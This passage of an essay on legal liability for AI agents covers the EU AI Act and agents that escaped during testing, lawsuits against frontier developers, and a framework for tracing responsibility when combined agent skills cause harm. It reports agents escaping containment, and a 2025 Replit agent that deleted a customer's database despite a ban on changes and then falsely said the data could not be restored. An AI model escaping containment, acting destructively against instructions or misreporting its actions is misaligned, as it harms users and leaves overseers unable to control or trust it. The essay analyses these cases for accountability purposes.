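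Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act very clearly does not apply to testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an escaped agent into service. An unnamed Commission official says the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

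The Commission told Soares, more broadly, that developers of the most advanced models have duties "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. This fits with the Commission's guidance on research only if a model that a company later sells counts as covered from the beginning, and some experimental models are never sold.

Scannell seems to have the better reading of the text. Article 2 excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act defines such testing as something a company does to gather data, and the agents reached the real world by accident. The Commission, however, better explains the exemption's purpose. Freedom of science does not include the freedom to enter other people's computers, and the escape harmed outsiders just as a release might have. If the courts side with Scannell, lawmakers could close the gap by requiring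 containment during testing.

Even then, the Act would not guarantee much. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company threatened with restrictions could say it had shut down the model involved and switched to another. He wants regulators to clarify what they can require to prevent the next incident, such as keeping models off the internet until the company fixes the problem.

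Hugging Face could not rely on the new Product Liability Directive, because it compensates only individuals. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, sees another problem in the directive, which lets a manufacturer argue that it lost control of a product against its will. Gori asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say that it did not want something to happen, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it, which is much closer to how people judge a zookeeper whose tiger has escaped.

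### A suit against the agenda

California has sued OpenAI to make it develop AI more safely. Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits that included Public Citizen asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing the most advanced models at all. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits' suit uses California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

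The nonprofits have found good evidence that the danger was foreseeable, because the defendants publicly predicted it. But a warning that AI might end civilisation is much less specific than a report that agents escaped in May. California can point to a better sandbox or closer monitoring as a reasonable alternative, but the nonprofits' alternative is to build something else or nothing. To assess that alternative, a judge would have to weigh a catastrophe of unknown probability against benefits that are also uncertain.

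The law the suit relies on creates another obstacle. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property, and a future catastrophe has not yet cost anyone either. An attorney general does not have to show such a loss. Courts also have much more experience deciding whether a defendant did something wrong than deciding what an industry should work on. Legislatures and regulators are better placed to make the second kind of decision because they can hear from everyone it affects and revise it later. The suit may still produce documents or testimony useful to them. Chatbot subscribers are already suing some of the same companies over an alleged agreement to slow down, so the courts will hear opposing complaints.

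### Harm from combinations of agents

All these cases start with an identifiable company, but some harms arise only when people combine several companies' products. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that use "skills", add-ons from different makers. Each skill can pass its own safety review even though the combination does harm.

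Suppose a household agent has one skill that finds and labels every device in the house, and another that saves electricity by turning off devices nobody has touched for a day. The first skill cannot turn anything off, and reviewers tested the second only on lamps. When the agent uses both skills together, it turns off a fridge full of insulin.

Hu and colleagues want such systems to keep records from which investigators can work out what each party contributed. They define the contribution as follows:

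causal contribution = (probability of the harm as things happened) − (probability of the harm without that party's decisions)

If the chance of spoiled insulin is 2 per cent with both skills and zero if either is missing, each maker's contribution is 2 percentage points. The method then divides responsibility among the parties that could reasonably have foreseen the harm, in proportion to their contributions. The test is what a well-informed party in that role should have anticipated, so that nobody gains by staying ignorant. If both makers should have foreseen the harm, each bears half the responsibility. If neither should have, all responsibility passes to institutions, such as standards bodies, that had the power to prevent the harm but did not use it.

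The formula goes wrong if either skill alone would have turned off the fridge. Each maker's contribution is then zero, as it was for the developer and the hospital when either failure would have been fatal. American courts faced this problem long ago in cases where two fires merged and burned down a house. Many hold each person who started a fire liable if that fire was a substantial factor in the damage.

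Harmful combinations are even harder to foresee. Hu and colleagues would require tests of every combination of components that might operate together. A marketplace with 1,000 skills has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million sets of three, so nobody could test them all. But the operator can foresee that some combinations will go wrong, even without knowing which ones, and can require a person's approval before an agent turns off anything it has not turned off before.

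Hu and colleagues also tested programs that read an agent's record as it works and estimate whether it will fail. The programs did much better than chance on four sets of tasks. In the set that involved using websites, an agent that went back to the homepage early had an estimated 86 per cent risk of failing, compared with 4 per cent for one that searched for something relevant to its task. Such warnings could let somebody intervene in time, but they do not show who caused a failure, because returning to the homepage may be a symptom of an earlier mistake. The tests also measured whether agents failed their tasks, rather than whether they caused harm, and an agent can complete its task while harming somebody else.

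Keeping records is worthwhile even without the formula. In 2025 an agent on the programming platform Replit wiped a customer's database despite his ban on changes at the time, then falsely told him that he could not restore the data. Medsker and Virmani conclude that systems should log their actions as they happen, because the agent that did the damage may also write the explanation afterwards. Logging costs money, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that it favours large companies. They reply that a lack of trust limits the use of agents more than the cost of keeping records would. That may be true of hospitals and banks, but a hobbyist who writes a free skill may stop offering it.

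Victims can sometimes get compensation without anyone working out exact shares of responsibility. Under the Product Liability Directive, if two makers are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either, and that maker can then try to recover part of it from the other. Someone injured by the loss of the insulin would still have to show that each product they sued over was defective, which a log would help them do. After that, tracing contributions mainly helps the companies split the payment between themselves.

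Logs are least useful for an effect such as rising rents across a town, because they would show each landlord's agent setting a price that was lawful by itself. To prove harm, the tenants would need evidence about the whole market, such as what happened to rents in similar towns where the agents could not see one another's prices.
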